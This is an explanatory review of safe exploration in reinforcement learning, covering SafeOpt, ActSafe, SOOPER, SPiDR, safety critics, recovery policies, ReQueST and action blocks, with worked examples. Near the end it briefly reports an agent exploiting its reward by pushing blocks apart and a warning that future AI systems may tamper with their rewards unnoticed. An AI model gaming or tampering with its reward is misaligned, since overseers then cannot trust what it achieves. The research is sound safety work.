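The network copied all three teachers well on familiar targets, but its errors on new ones were six to eight times larger with the safe teachers. A small language model that copied a safe office assistant had a similar but smaller gap. The table reports differences from the teacher, not crashes, and the agents learned only by imitation. The proof also depends on technical conditions, and in some cases its formula doesn't guarantee that safety is harder. Still, the experiments give a good reason not to assume that an agent skilled at a new task will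 also be safe in it.

Other researchers let the agent adapt after it enters a new environment. Zhang, Cheung and colleagues (2020), in *Cautious Adaptation For Reinforcement Learning in Safety-Critical Settings*, trained agents in varied simulations where failure did no harm, so that the agents could estimate risk in a new environment and avoid potentially catastrophic actions while learning about it. These agents failed less often and earned more reward than the alternatives. *Safe In-Context Reinforcement Learning* (2025) describes agents that adapt to a new task without retraining while keeping harm within a chosen limit, but it warns that risk remains from hazards nobody modelled.

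Kwon and colleagues added a forecaster that estimated each new patient's response from recent readings and discouraged recommendations likely to cause harm. In type 2 diabetes treated with a pump, this raised the share of time that blood sugar was in the healthy range by about 14 percentage points for the two algorithms that gained most. It helped little when the underlying policy was poor, and it made blood sugar more variable for some patients without a pump.

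### How wide should caution be?

Shepard's formula gives a rough way to compare too much caution with too little. If e^(−λd) is the chance that something at distance d from a known danger is also dangerous, an agent should avoid it when

e^(−λd) × harm > cost of avoiding it

which means up to a distance of ln(harm / cost) / λ. With λ = 1, the agent should keep a distance of 2.3 from a harm ten times as bad as the cost of avoiding it, and 6.9 from one a thousand times as bad.

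Suppose the agent uses a λ of 1 when the true value is 0.5. It stops being careful at a distance of 6.9, where the chance of harm is still about 3%. If harm means a loss of 1,000 and avoidance a loss of 1, the agent loses about 32 on average in each encounter at that distance to save 1. If it makes the opposite mistake, it loses at most 1 per encounter. That favours caution, but these small losses may add up if the agent meets many more harmless things than dangerous ones. Halving λ also doubles the radius of the region the agent avoids, which makes the region four times as large in two dimensions and increases it even more in higher dimensions. Excess caution also tends to last because of the hot stove effect.

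*SAFTER* (2026) describes a safety filter that helped simulated robots succeed more often in unfamiliar layouts. However, the robots' successful trips generally took longer than with simpler filters that use only the robot's current state.

In some tasks, avoiding one harm causes another. Insulin lowers dangerously high blood sugar but can push it dangerously low. Kwon and colleagues also tested fixed safety rules that gave large doses of insulin when blood sugar was high. This sometimes pushed it too low, and the rules then recommended food, which raised it again. Patients often did worse with these rules than with no safeguard.

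## How can an agent widen the range of actions it knows to be safe?

In *safe-set expansion*, an agent starts with a few actions it knows are safe, measures how safe they are, and works out which similar actions must also be safe. It then tries one of those, measures again, and repeats the process to widen the set. The agent doesn't have to experience any harm, but it needs a safe place to start and a reliable way to infer the safety of actions similar to those it has measured.

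### Working outwards from a safe setting

Suppose the delivery robot's wheels vibrate by an amount that depends on the speed setting it picks before each trip. The *safety value* of a setting is how far the vibration stays below the level that would wreck the robot, so any setting with a value of zero or more is safe. The robot has run at 1.0 and measured a value of 0.8. If the value can change by at most 2 per unit of speed (the Lipschitz assumption), it can't fall below zero until the setting exceeds 1.0 + 0.8/2 = 1.4. The robot can therefore try 1.4 next.

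| Setting tried | Safety value measured | Safe up to |
|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 0.8 | 1.40 |
| 1.4 | 0.5 | 1.65 |
| 1.65 | 0.1 | 1.70 |

The steps get shorter near the danger, because a small safety value vouches for very little beyond it.

Suppose the wheels shake violently at settings between 1.72 and 2.1 but run smoothly above that, as some machines do. The robot will never reach the smooth range, even if 2.3 is safer and faster than anything it has tried. Each measurement can only show that every setting within a certain distance is safe, so it can't show that 2.3 is safe when there are dangerous settings in between. More measurements at 1.7 don't help. Somebody would have to tell the robot that 2.3 is safe, which would give it a second starting point.

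Noise shortens the steps further. If the robot knows each value only to within 0.1, it must treat a reading of 0.8 as 0.7 and stop at 1.35. A reading of 0.1 would not show that any new action is safe.

### Gaussian processes

A slope limit describes only the steepest possible change, while a *Gaussian process* assigns probabilities to the possible shapes of the whole unknown curve. Before any measurement, it treats the values at any group of settings as a draw from a joint normal distribution. A formula called the *kernel* gives the correlation between the values at two settings, which is usually high when the settings are close together. Each measurement updates the estimate everywhere, most strongly nearby.

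Suppose the robot starts with an estimate of 0 and a standard deviation of 1 at every setting, and the correlation between two settings at distance d is ρ = e^(−2d²). After one exact measurement y, the update is

- new estimate = ρ × y
- new standard deviation = √(1 − ρ²)

The robot measures 0.8 at a setting of 1.0. The last column shows a cautious lower bound, which is the estimate minus two standard deviations.

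| Setting | Estimate | Standard deviation | Lower bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 0.80 | 0 | 0.80 |
| 1.1 | 0.78 | 0.20 | 0.39 |
| 1.2 | 0.74 | 0.38 | −0.03 |
| 1.5 | 0.49 | 0.80 | −1.10 |

The robot shouldn't try 1.5, even though the estimate there is well above zero, because it knows almost nothing about that setting. It can try 1.1 but not 1.2. If it subtracted four standard deviations from the estimate instead of two, it couldn't try 1.1 either.

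### SafeOpt

Sui, Gotovos and colleagues (2015), in *Safe Exploration for Optimization with Gaussian Processes*, combined these confidence bounds with a slope limit in an algorithm called SafeOpt. It looks for the setting with the highest value and tries to avoid any setting whose value is below a threshold. Later versions let designers set safety limits separately from the goal. Each round has five steps:

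1. Calculate a lower and an upper bound on the value of every setting.
2. Add a setting to the safe set if the lower bound of some safe setting, minus the slope limit times the distance between the two, is still above the threshold.
3. Within the safe set, find the settings that could be the best, meaning those whose upper bound is at least as high as every lower bound.
4. Find the settings that could enlarge the safe set if their value turned out to be as high as their upper bound.
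5. Try whichever setting from steps 3 and 4 has the widest gap between its bounds, and record the result.

For example, suppose the value at 1.0 lies between 0.75 and 0.85, and the value at 1.3 lies between 0.15 and 1.05. With a threshold of zero, both settings are safe. The second might be better than the first, and with a slope limit of 2, testing it might show that settings up to 1.825 are also safe. Its range of possible values is also wider, so SafeOpt tries it.

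Step 4 distinguishes SafeOpt from an algorithm that only looks for high values inside the safe set. Such an algorithm may skip mediocre settings that it would have to test to reach a better region. Sui and colleagues compared the two on 100 random functions, and the other algorithm sometimes got stuck for this reason.

They proved that, with high probability, SafeOpt never tries an unsafe setting and eventually finds one that is nearly as good as the best it can safely reach. It may not find the best setting overall, because of gaps like the one in the robot's speed range.

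Sui and colleagues also tested SafeOpt on recorded data. In one test, it recommended films to a user who had given *Return of the Jedi* top marks, and films the user would rate below average counted as unsafe. Its first four suggestions, starting with *The Empire Strikes Back*, were all safe. An algorithm without the safety rule suggested *So I Married an Axe Murderer* on its fourth try, which the user had rated below average. In another test, on muscle responses from rats with spinal injuries, SafeOpt explored much of the range of electrical stimulation it could reach safely, while the algorithm without the safety rule soon chose a setting below the threshold. The film test depended on the user liking *Return of the Jedi*, because otherwise SafeOpt would have had no safe set to enlarge.

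SafeOpt suits problems with only a few parameters to adjust. *Safe Controller Optimization for Quadrotors with Gaussian Processes* (2015) used it to tune the controllers of small flying robots, starting from parameter values already known to be safe. But SafeOpt has to check a list of possible combinations of values. With 50 values for each of two parameters, the list has 2,500 entries, and with six parameters it has about 16 billion. A neural network that controls a robot may have millions of parameters, which would make the list far too long to check.

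### Being able to return

SafeOpt also assumes that one trial doesn't affect the next. That is reasonable for film recommendations, but a moving robot starts each action where the last one ended. Suppose a ramp leads down to a loading bay and is too steep for the robot to climb. Every spot on the ramp and in the bay is harmless, but a robot that drives down can't get back.

Moldovan and Abbeel had already required that a robot be able to get home with a chosen probability. According to Sui and colleagues, this more general problem has drawbacks: a safe policy doesn't always exist, the algorithms are much more complicated, and there was no proof that exploration would end with a good policy. In *Safe Exploration in Finite Markov Decision Processes with Gaussian Processes* (2016), Turchetta, Berkenkamp and Krause combined the return requirement with safe-set expansion. Their agent adds a state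 to its safe set only if it can reach that state safely and also get back, so it would leave out the loading bay, from which it couldn't get back.

*Safe Model-based Reinforcement Learning with Stability Guarantees* (Berkenkamp, Turchetta and colleagues, 2017) uses a different test for systems that move continuously, such as a pendulum. The test relies on a *Lyapunov function*, which works like a measure of energy. If a controller lowers the energy at every step from anywhere inside a region, the system can't leave that region. Suppose the energy is now 1.0 and the model predicts 0.7 for the next step, give or take 0.2. The energy will then be at most 0.9, so the state passes. If the margin were 0.4, the energy could rise to 1.1 and the state would fail. As the agent collects data, the margins shrink and the safe region can grow.

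This method divided the state space into a grid, which becomes enormous when there are many state variables. It also needed somebody to reset the system to a chosen state after every time step.

### ActSafe

*ACTSAFE* (As, Sukhija and colleagues, 2025) extended safe-set expansion to agents with far more complicated policies. The agent learns a model of how the world responds to its actions and estimates how uncertain each prediction is. This gives it a range of *plausible models*, all consistent with the data so far. The designers set a safety limit and supply at least one policy that stays within it.

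ActSafe accepts a policy only if the expected safety penalty stays within a set limit under the worst plausible model. Among the accepted policies, it picks the one that could, under some plausible model, take the agent through the most uncertain situations, ignoring reward for now.

Suppose the budget is 25 and the robot is considering three policies:

| Policy | Expected cost under the plausible models | What the robot could learn |
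|---|---|---|
| Keep to the middle of the corridor | 2 to 8 | Little |
| Drive close to the walls | 5 to 20 | A lot |
| Take the shortcut past the stairs | 10 to 40 | Most |

The shortcut could exceed the budget, so the robot drives close to the walls. Driving there might teach it enough about its steering to narrow the range for the shortcut to between 12 and 22, which would make the shortcut acceptable. After a fixed number of episodes, the robot stops exploring for information and looks for the acceptable policy with the highest reward.

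The main theorem guarantees that, with high probability, expected cost stays within the budget in every episode and the final policy is nearly as good as the best one the agent could safely reach. However, the worst-case upper limit on the number of episodes needed contains the sixth power of the episode length, so doubling the length multiplies that limit by at least 64. The method learned much faster in experiments.

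In simulations of a pendulum and a pole balanced on a cart, ActSafe used Gaussian processes and stayed within the safety limits throughout ten episodes of exploration. A version that relied on the model's best estimate, without allowing for error, broke those limits. ActSafe ended with a somewhat lower reward than the less cautious methods it was compared with.

The researchers then replaced the Gaussian processes with several neural networks that learned from camera images, and measured uncertainty by how much the networks disagreed. On Safety Gym tasks, ActSafe exceeded the cost limit much less than three other methods, including CPO. But every method first collected data for 200,000 steps without having to be safe. As and colleagues explained that a network with random initial weights can't keep an agent safe without some prior knowledge. This warm-up, which they compared to practice under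 supervision, made up less than 5% of the data. It would still be too long for a robot that could fall down the stairs during it.

### SOOPER: a cautious policy to fall back on

In *Safe Exploration via Policy Priors*, Wendl, As and colleagues (2026) introduced SOOPER, an algorithm that starts with a complete policy that is safe but not very good, instead of a warm-up. This *prior policy* can come from a simulator or recorded data, but it has to be trained pessimistically to account for possible errors in either source. A prior policy for the delivery robot might drive slowly and keep well away from the stairs.

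The agent tries its own, more ambitious policy, and before each action it runs this test:

cost so far + predicted cost of this action and of following the prior policy afterwards + allowance for uncertainty < budget

If the action passes, the agent takes it. If not, the agent switches to the prior policy for the rest of the episode. Suppose the budget is 25, and ignore discounting. The robot has incurred a cost of 10, the prediction is 4 and the allowance is 6. The total is 20, which is within the budget, so the robot takes the action. Later the cost so far is 14, the prediction is 5 and the allowance is 8. The total is now 27, which exceeds the budget, so the robot switches to the prior policy.

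Switching at that point isn't too late, because the previous action passed the test only if the robot could take it and then follow the prior policy without exceeding the budget. The robot can also visit places the prior policy would avoid, as long as the budget still covers returning to that policy.

The agent improves its policy by practising inside its learned model. A practice episode ends wherever the test would trigger a switch to the prior policy, and the agent receives a low estimate of the reward the prior policy would have earned from there. If that estimate is 30 and another route earns 50 without triggering the switch, the agent learns to take the other route. It also gets a bonus for visiting uncertain situations, which helps it improve the model. Unlike ActSafe, it pursues reward and information together from the start.

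When Wendl and colleagues removed the early endings, the agent kept incurring high costs in two tasks because nothing in its practice taught it to avoid triggering the switch. With the early endings, it used the prior policy less and less.

### What SOOPER guarantees

Wendl and colleagues proved two theorems about SOOPER. The first says that, with high probability, the expected cost is within the budget in every episode. It assumes that

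- random disturbances follow a normal distribution;
- the designers know how sharply the dynamics, rewards and costs can change, and have a limit on how complicated the dynamics are;
- the model's uncertainty is *calibrated*, so that the true dynamics lie within the stated margins with high probability;
- the prior policy stays within the budget under every model that is plausible at the start.

The second theorem limits the total regret over N episodes to the order of

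Γ^(7/2) × √N

where Γ measures how much the agent's observations could reveal about the dynamics. Γ itself grows with the number of episodes, and the bound is sublinear only if it grows more slowly than the seventh root of N. Very smooth dynamics meet that condition.

The first theorem limits *expected* cost, so a single trip can still exceed the budget. The allowance for uncertainty can also be very large. With a discount factor of 0.99, four state variables, a maximum cost of 1 per step, noise with a standard deviation of 0.1 and margins of two standard deviations, the theorem multiplies model uncertainty by about 5,900. An uncertainty of 0.005 at a single step would then add about 30 to the predicted cost, enough on its own to exceed a budget of 25. In practice, researchers can choose the size of the allowance. In the cart-and-pole task, larger allowances kept costs within the limit more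 consistently but earned less reward.

### Tests on simulated robots and a real car

Wendl and colleagues trained prior policies in simulators that differed from the test environments, for instance in friction or pole length. In all five tasks, SOOPER stayed within the limit throughout learning and earned at least as much reward as any other method that also stayed within it. They judged this by averages over 128 trips, so individual trips may have exceeded the limit.

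SOOPER also controlled a real remote-controlled race car, choosing an action 60 times a second. The car had to reach a goal behind three tyres, despite delays in its controls and position readings. The cost of hitting a tyre depended on the car's energy, so a light touch counted for much less than a crash. The prior policy came from a physics simulator. Averaged over five runs with different random seeds, SOOPER earned roughly twice the prior policy's reward after training on the real car, and it stayed within the cost limit throughout training. In a second version of the experiment, the prior policy came from about ten minutes of recorded driving, and SOOPER again improved on it while staying within the limit.

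The prior policy also helps the agent learn. In a navigation task with an unusually small goal, agents that started from scratch failed to learn within 200 episodes. Another agent started with the prior policy's skills, but its only response to an emergency was to brake. It stayed within the limit but learned more slowly than SOOPER, because a braked robot discovers nothing about how to reach the goal.

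Vignola and colleagues criticised ActSafe and SOOPER for being too cautious and for relying on exploration settings that are hard to tune. Their method draws several possible models at random and accepts a policy only if it is safe in all of them. It explores to gather information only when the most rewarding policy wouldn't provide enough. In three runs on a similar race car, it also improved on its prior policy without breaking the limit.

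In theory, though, the agent may need a huge number of models. Suppose there are four state variables, the limit on complexity is 2, and a random model of one variable has a 5% chance of staying within the required distance of zero. By Vignola and colleagues' formula, the agent would need about 1.4 billion models to be 95% sure that one is close enough to the truth. They found that far fewer were enough in practice, but the proof doesn't cover those smaller numbers.

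### When the uncertainty is wrong

All these methods fail if the agent is too confident. In the Gaussian process example, a margin of two standard deviations made a setting of 1.1 acceptable and a margin of four did not, so somebody has to choose the right margin. With a 5% allowed chance of failure, the formula in the original SafeOpt proof requires more than 360 standard deviations by the hundredth trial, even if the data can reveal very little about the function. An agent with a margin that wide may never leave its starting point.

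Programmers therefore replaced the proven margins with narrower rules of thumb, usually two standard deviations, which cancels the guarantee. Fiedler, Menn and colleagues (2024) reported in *On Safety in Safe Bayesian Optimization* that, as far as they knew, every implementation of SafeOpt and its variants had done this. In their experiments, such margins could miss the true function by a significant amount even in fairly easy cases. They also showed that newer formulas give margins narrow enough to use, which solves the problem when a Gaussian process is a suitable model.

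The reliability of neural networks is harder to guarantee. In their larger experiments, ActSafe and SOOPER measure uncertainty by how much several networks disagree. Wendl and colleagues found this reliable in practice. But if the networks share a mistake, as the digit-reading networks did with the letters O, S and Z, pessimism adds almost nothing to the predicted cost.

### When the world is less smooth than assumed

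The newer margins still require an upper limit on the function's *norm*, a single number that grows as the function gets larger or more jagged. According to *Safety in safe Bayesian optimization and its ramifications for control* (Fiedler, Menn and Trimpe, 2025), engineers currently cannot work out such a limit from what they usually know about a machine. In the paper's tests, SafeOpt committed significant safety violations when the limit it was given was too low.

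LoSBO relies only on a slope limit and a limit on measurement noise for its safety. It still uses a Gaussian process to choose which setting to try, but not to determine which settings are safe, so a bad guess by the Gaussian process can only slow the search. Engineers may be able to get a slope limit from physics or a detailed simulation. *Safe exploration in reproducing kernel Hilbert spaces* (2025) objects that estimating a slope limit from data is about as hard as estimating the norm, and offers a method that overestimates the norm from data instead. LoSBO is therefore the better choice when engineers understand the machine well, but it has less of an advantage when they have only measurements.

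Overestimating the slope limit is safer than underestimating it. But if the designers of the speed experiment used a limit of 8 instead of 2, the first measurement would show that settings are safe only up to 1.1 instead of 1.4, and the robot would need many more trials. It might also stop short of a good setting that it could have reached safely.

### When the starting policy is unsafe

If the starting policy is unsafe, SOOPER's test would keep switching control to a policy that causes harm, and SOOPER would predict too little harm from the switch. This could happen if the designers trained the policy in a simulator that left out something important, such as a wet floor. The policy also has to cope with the situations that the agent's experiments lead to. A slow, careful driver may do well from the usual starting line but badly when it takes over a car already heading for a tyre at full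 speed. SOOPER has to use its learned model to predict how much harm the policy would cause from there.

Starting with too much caution does less harm. Wendl and colleagues tested SOOPER on one task with three prior policies, each cautious to a different degree. SOOPER stayed within the safety limit and reached near-optimal performance with all three.

### When nobody can reset the agent

ActSafe, SOOPER and the method of Vignola and colleagues all learn in episodes, and someone or something has to return the agent to a suitable starting state after each one. If the race car ends an episode wedged under a shelf, a person can lift it out. Without help, the car would begin its next episode there, where nobody has shown that its prior policy is safe.

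The method in *Safely Learning Controlled Stochastic Dynamics* (Brogat-Motte, Rudi and Bonalli, 2025) learns to estimate both the chance that a way of controlling a system will keep it safe and the chance that the system will end in a state from which it can be reset. It tries only controls for which cautious estimates of both chances are high enough. A drone can usually be reset during training, but an operator may be able to restart a batch of chemicals only before an irreversible reaction begins.

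The method still needs one control that the designers know to be safe and one from which they know they can reset. It preserves the ability to reset, but it still needs resets because it learns from repeated runs. Wendl and colleagues and Vignola and colleagues both list learning from a single continuous run, with no resets, among the problems they have yet to solve.

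## How can dangerous actions be tried out without real harm?

An agent can learn about dangerous actions without doing damage. A delivery robot could fall down a simulated staircase, practise in a padded training area, learn from imagined falls that a person has labelled as bad, or study records of how others behaved. What it learns must then also work in the real building.

### Simulators and the gap to reality

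In a simulator, the robot can fall as often as necessary, and the designers then copy the finished policy to the real machine. But simulated physics differs from real physics, a problem called the *sim-to-real gap*. If the real floor is slipperier than the simulated one, a robot that stops just short of the stairs in simulation may slide over the edge of the real ones.

Engineers usually deal with this by *domain randomisation*, which means training the robot in many simulators that differ in friction, weight or motor strength. They hope that the real building resembles some of them. *SPiDR* (As, Qu and colleagues, 2025) showed that this can fail even when every simulator is nearly right. In an example adapted from the paper, the limit on collision risk is 2%. The fast route has a risk of 2% in every simulator and the slow route 1%, but the real risks are 3% and 2%. The robot learns to take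 the fast route, which meets the limit in every simulator but exceeds it in reality.

SPiDR makes the robot more cautious where the simulators disagree. At each step of training, several simulators predict the next state from the same state and action, and the algorithm raises the cost by an amount that depends on the spread:

cost used in training = ordinary cost + λ × variance of the predictions

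Suppose the robot brakes gently, and two simulators predict that it will end up 2.0 and 2.2 metres along the corridor. The variance is 0.01. If it brakes hard at high speed and the simulators predict 2 and 4 metres, the variance is 1. With λ = 0.5, the added cost is 0.005 in the first case and 0.5 in the second, so driving fast uses up far more of the cost budget.

A proof by As and colleagues shows that the final policy stays within its budget in reality if the penalty is at least as large as the harm that simulator error could add. Nobody can measure that error in advance, so As and colleagues suggested starting on the real machine with a large λ and lowering it until the measured cost comes close to the budget. The first run is therefore safe only if the initial λ is large enough.

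Policies trained entirely in simulation were then run on a real remote-controlled car and a real four-legged robot. Those trained with SPiDR stayed within the safety limit on both machines. Those trained with ordinary domain randomisation met the limits in simulation but far exceeded them on the real machines. With SPiDR's extra caution, the four-legged robot walked about as well as without it, and the car earned more reward because the less cautious policies tended to overshoot the target. On a simulated car, training with a much wider range of throttle settings didn't make ordinary randomisation safe.

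But the simulators' predictions can differ only because of things the engineers have varied. In the example of the two routes, every simulator makes the same error, so comparing them wouldn't single out the fast route. If none of the simulators contains a glass door, they will all predict that the way is clear.

### Safety critics and recovery policies

An agent can also use its practice to learn a general estimate of danger, and take that estimate with it to a new task. Srinivasan, Eysenbach and colleagues (2020), in *Learning to be Safe*, trained a *safety critic*, a network that estimates the chance that an action will lead to failure later on. The critic gives a failed state a value of 1. For any other state, it learns from what comes next:

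estimate for an action = γ × average estimate for the action that follows

With γ = 0.9, an action that causes a fall on the next step gets 0.9, and an action that makes a fall inevitable two steps later gets 0.81. The estimate therefore also reflects falls that are several steps away, which is useful when the fatal choice comes well before the harm, as with the jumps in CoinRun. While the agent learns its new task, it considers only actions with an estimate below a threshold. If there are none, it takes the action with the lowest estimate.

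Discounting also makes an action look safer the later its harm comes. If the threshold is 0.2, an action that guarantees a fall 16 steps later scores about 0.19, so the agent may take it.

In a simulated navigation task with a narrow bridge between two lava pits, the agent fell only 1% of the time while learning. A simulated four-legged robot practised at 0.3 metres per second and then learned to run at 0.4. It fell about 5% of the time with a critic and about three times as often without one. In a third task, where a robot hand had to turn a cube, the agent with the critic dropped the cube least often, but the agent without one became better at turning it.

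Srinivasan and colleagues' guarantee assumes that the practice covered every situation and action the agent meets later. Their agent's route also depended on the threshold. It took the long way round the lava at 0.05 and crossed the bridge at 0.2. A related method from 2020, Conservative Safety Critics, trains the critic to overestimate danger. But *Safe Autonomous Racing via Approximate Reachability on Ego-vision* (2021) points out that the critic does so only on average, so it can still underestimate the danger of a particular action.

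After rejecting a dangerous action, an agent still needs a way back to safety. *Recovery RL* (Thananjeyan, Balakrishna and colleagues, 2020) adds a separate *recovery policy*, which learns only to choose actions that lower the critic's estimate of danger. A task policy pursues the reward, and the recovery policy takes over whenever the task policy proposes an action that looks too risky. The critic first learns from recorded failures, which people can stage under supervision.

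When the recovery policy takes over, the algorithm stores the result as if the action the task policy proposed had caused it. The task policy then learns that proposing to drive at a wall leads to a retreat and no reward. Without this relabelling, it might keep proposing the same action, because the stored data would not link the proposal to its result.

Thananjeyan and colleagues measured each method's ratio of successes to failures, so a method could score well and still fail sometimes. Recovery RL scored 2 to 20 times higher than the next best method in simulation, and 3 times higher on a physical robot that avoided obstacles using camera images.

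### Aiming for no failures at all

Pecqueux-Guézénec, Doncieux and Perrin-Gilbert (2025), in *Learning to explore when mistakes are not allowed*, combined simulated practice with a policy for getting out of danger. They compared this to a hiker, who can explore an unknown mountain because balancing works the same way everywhere. They first trained a safety policy to recover from a wide variety of starting positions. They then trained a second policy to reach goals, with the safety policy ready to take over.

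The switch between them depends on how long a recovery would take. The critics estimate how many steps the safety policy would need to return to a stable state, averaged over the worst tenth of the possibilities. In a task where a cart balances a pole, the safety policy took control when the estimate rose above 70 steps and gave it back when the estimate fell below 30. It also took control if the agent seemed likely to come too close to a failure. The other task used a simulated drone. In both tasks, the agent would fail if it did nothing.

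The worst run with the pole had 27 failures in 500,000 steps, and the worst with the drone had 7 in a million. Some runs had none. With the pole, the agent reached about 70% of its goals, while an ordinary learner that ignored safety reached 98%. Setting both thresholds to 30 eliminated failures in every run, but the agent reached very few goals.

With the pole, every failure happened after the safety policy had taken over. In a typical case, its critics' estimates differed sharply just before the failure, which suggests that the policy had been trained too little in such situations. Results also depended heavily on the practice phase. One safety policy led to no failures in three runs, while the worst led to more than 25 in a single run. Since the second phase also took place in simulation, the experiment didn't test whether the safety policy would still work on a real machine.

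### Learning from imagined behaviour

Safety critics need somebody or something to fail first. Reddy, Dragan and colleagues (2019), in *Learning Human Objectives by Evaluating Hypothetical Behavior*, tried to avoid this with a method called ReQueST, in which a person judges imagined behaviour before the agent acts. It works as follows:

1. A network learns to predict how the world responds to actions, from records of random or careful behaviour.
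2. The algorithm uses this model to produce imagined sequences of events.
3. A person labels each step as good, neutral or unsafe.
4. Several networks learn to predict the labels, and the algorithm returns to step 2 until the person is satisfied with their predictions.
5. The agent starts to act, using the model and the predicted labels to plan.

Most random sequences would show the delivery robot in an ordinary corridor, and labelling them would waste the person's time. ReQueST instead searches for four kinds of sequence:

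- **Sequences that the networks disagree about**, such as the robot stopping with one wheel near the top step. The person's answer is likely to change the predictions.
- **Sequences with the highest predicted reward.** If a network has mistaken the lift shaft for a shortcut, the person sees the mistake before the robot can act on it.
- **Sequences with the lowest predicted reward.** These supply examples of danger, which are rare in ordinary behaviour.
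- **Sequences unlike any that the person has labelled**, so that the questions cover a wide range of situations.

Reddy and colleagues tested ReQueST in a square area with a goal and a trap. During training, the agent started in the corner far from the trap, but in the test it started in the opposite corner and had to get round the trap to reach the goal. Methods that requested labels for the agent's real behaviour learned nothing about the trap, because the agent had hardly ever gone there. Their agents crashed 75% of the time. ReQueST generated hypothetical positions all over the square, learned to recognise every unsafe one, and produced an agent that never crashed. Early on, its networks also wrongly predicted a high reward in the far corner, beyond the goal. The search for high rewards exposed this error, and the labels corrected it.

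The test conditions favored ReQueST, which did no better than the alternatives, and sometimes did worse, when the agent started in the same place as in training. A program that knew the right answers took the place of the person, and the researchers wrote the rules of movement for the square by hand. For a car-racing game, the model learned from random driving, which would be dangerous on a real road.

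### ReQueST with real people

In *Learning human objectives by evaluating hypothetical behaviours*, Leike and Reddy (2019) suggested moving to more realistic 3D worlds as a next step. Rahtz, Varma and colleagues (2022) did this in *Safe Deep RL in 3D Environments using Human Feedback*. They also replaced the earlier paper's random behaviour and simulated labels with behaviour and labels from people. Twenty contractors spent a total of 160 hours exploring a video-game arena where they could eat apples but had to avoid falling off the edge. A network learned from their play to generate video of what would happen next.

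Labelling took another 10 hours. Contractors watched short generated clips and drew a curve of how well the agent was doing at each moment, with the lowest score near the edge. The finished agent simulated 128 sequences of 100 actions, carried out the first 50 actions of the best one, and then planned again.

An ordinary learner fell off the edge more than 900 times, even in the best case, before it learned not to. Training with ReQueST involved 3 to 20 times fewer falls, all caused by contractors' mistakes. The ReQueST agent ate two of the three apples on average, while the ordinary learner ate all three.

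In another version of the arena, the distance between two blocks determined an ordinary learner's reward, and touching the blocks counted as unsafe. The ordinary learner pushed the blocks apart for a high reward and mostly ignored the apples. ReQueST produced the only agent that could do the task, because its rewards came mainly from people's judgements, which moving the blocks didn't change.

The generated video was often poor. Apples shimmered in and out of view, and long scenes sometimes dissolved into a jumble of colours. Rahtz and colleagues had hoped people could check an agent by watching it in the learned model, but the model wasn't accurate enough. They instead chose some of the settings by how well the agent did in the actual arena, which they acknowledged wouldn't be an option in the real world.

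They left a test on a real robot for future work. Later in 2022, *Discovering Generalizable Spatial Goal Representations via Graph-based Active Reward Learning* used ReQueST as a comparison method but replaced its learned model with an exact physics simulator, so the comparison tested how well ReQueST chooses its questions, not whether it can learn about danger safely. Other researchers have continued to train agents inside learned models, as in SafeDreamer (2023) and SOOPER's practice episodes, but SOOPER relies on designers to define the cost.

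### Learning from records

In *offline reinforcement learning*, an agent learns only from records of past behaviour. The delivery robot might stay still and study records from a year of trips that a caretaker steered by remote control. The method has difficulty with actions that the records don't contain.

Suppose ten such actions each have a true value of 0, and a network estimates their values with errors that have a standard deviation of 1. The highest of the ten estimates will be about 1.5 on average. A learner that picks the action with the highest estimate will therefore tend to pick the one the network overestimates most. An ordinary learner would try the action and discover the mistake, but an offline learner can't, and its updates carry the error back into its estimates for earlier states.

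Offline methods therefore penalize actions that are missing from the records. One way is to train several networks and use the lowest of their estimates, much as the cautious digit-reading agent did. Their estimates tend to differ most for actions with little data, so those actions usually get low values.

Pecqueux-Guézénec and colleagues used the same rule when they trained their goal-seeking policy. At first the safety policy produced most of the data, so the goal-seeking policy could easily have overrated actions it had hardly tried.

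This caution also applies to useful actions. If the caretaker never took the shortcut past the kitchen, the robot has as much reason to avoid it as to avoid the stairwell. The records can also make a dangerous action look safe if its accidents are too rare to appear in them. Because the action itself does appear, the penalty for missing data doesn't protect the robot. Rahtz and colleagues added that if there is no simulator, testing how safe an offline-trained agent is may require risking a real accident.

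### Dangers missing from the practice

A robot can't learn that wet floors are dangerous if its simulators, imagined scenes and records never include them. A penalty on unfamiliar actions may still keep it off them, but only if the robot can tell a wet floor from a dry one.

People can fill some of these gaps. Rahtz and colleagues repeated their experiment after removing every recording in which a contractor had done something unsafe. The new agent was about as safe as the old one, even though its model's training data no longer included any falls. The generated clips still showed the edge of the arena, and the contractors who scored them knew what would happen to somebody who went over it.

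That works only if a visible warning comes before the harm. For example, when a robot holds a porcelain cup high above a stone floor, everything looks fine until its grip opens. Rahtz and colleagues suggested that practice with plastic cups might help, if the model can apply the lesson to porcelain. They also warned that people can label only the dangers they recognise, and that future AI systems may find ways to tamper with their rewards without any human noticing.

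## What can block an unsafe action at the moment of choice?

A block checks each action an agent proposes and stops the unsafe ones before the agent takes them. Unlike a mentor, who helps only when the agent asks, a block also checks actions the agent has no doubts about. The agent can then explore at random and stay safe, as long as the block can identify unsafe actions.

### Masking, replacement and projection

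In *Provably Safe Reinforcement Learning*, Krasowski, Thumm and colleagues (2022) surveyed 47 papers on methods that guarantee safety both during and after learning, and sorted the methods by how they handle an unsafe action. Suppose the delivery robot is near the stairwell, where any speed up to 0.4 is safe, and its policy would choose 1.0. *Action masking* removes speeds above 0.4 before the robot chooses. *Action replacement* lets the robot propose 1.0, then substitutes a safe speed, either a random one or a fixed fallback such as braking to 0. *Action projection* substitutes the safe speed nearest to the proposal, which is 0.4.

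All three need a check that looks beyond the next moment. It may approve an action only if every state the action could lead to also has an approved action. A robot that starts with an approved action will then always have another. A block that acts too late can't help. *From Refusal to Recovery* (2025) makes this point about guardrails for AI agents, and the gas turbine's supercritical states are another example.

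Krasowski and colleagues compared the three methods on a simulated pendulum and a simulated quadrotor. No agent with a block broke the safety rules, while ordinary learners were still breaking them after their rewards had levelled off. On the quadrotor, agents using replacement earned the most reward on average and needed intervention least often. Rounding errors sometimes left projection's calculation without a solution. Projection also moved actions only to the edge of the safe range, which tended to leave fewer safe actions for the next step. Two simple tasks are not enough to show which method is best in general.

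### The smallest safe correction

Dalal, Dvijotham and colleagues (2018), in *Safe Exploration in Continuous Action Spaces*, reduced projection to a formula that takes three lines of code. Their *safety layer* sits between the policy and the machine. A small network first learns from recorded steps how strongly the action affects the next cost, which the layer then predicts with a straight line:

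next cost ≈ c + g × a

Here c is the present cost, a is the action and g is the sensitivity of the cost to the action. If the policy proposes a₀ and the limit is C, the layer has to

minimise ½(a − a₀)², subject to c + g × a ≤ C

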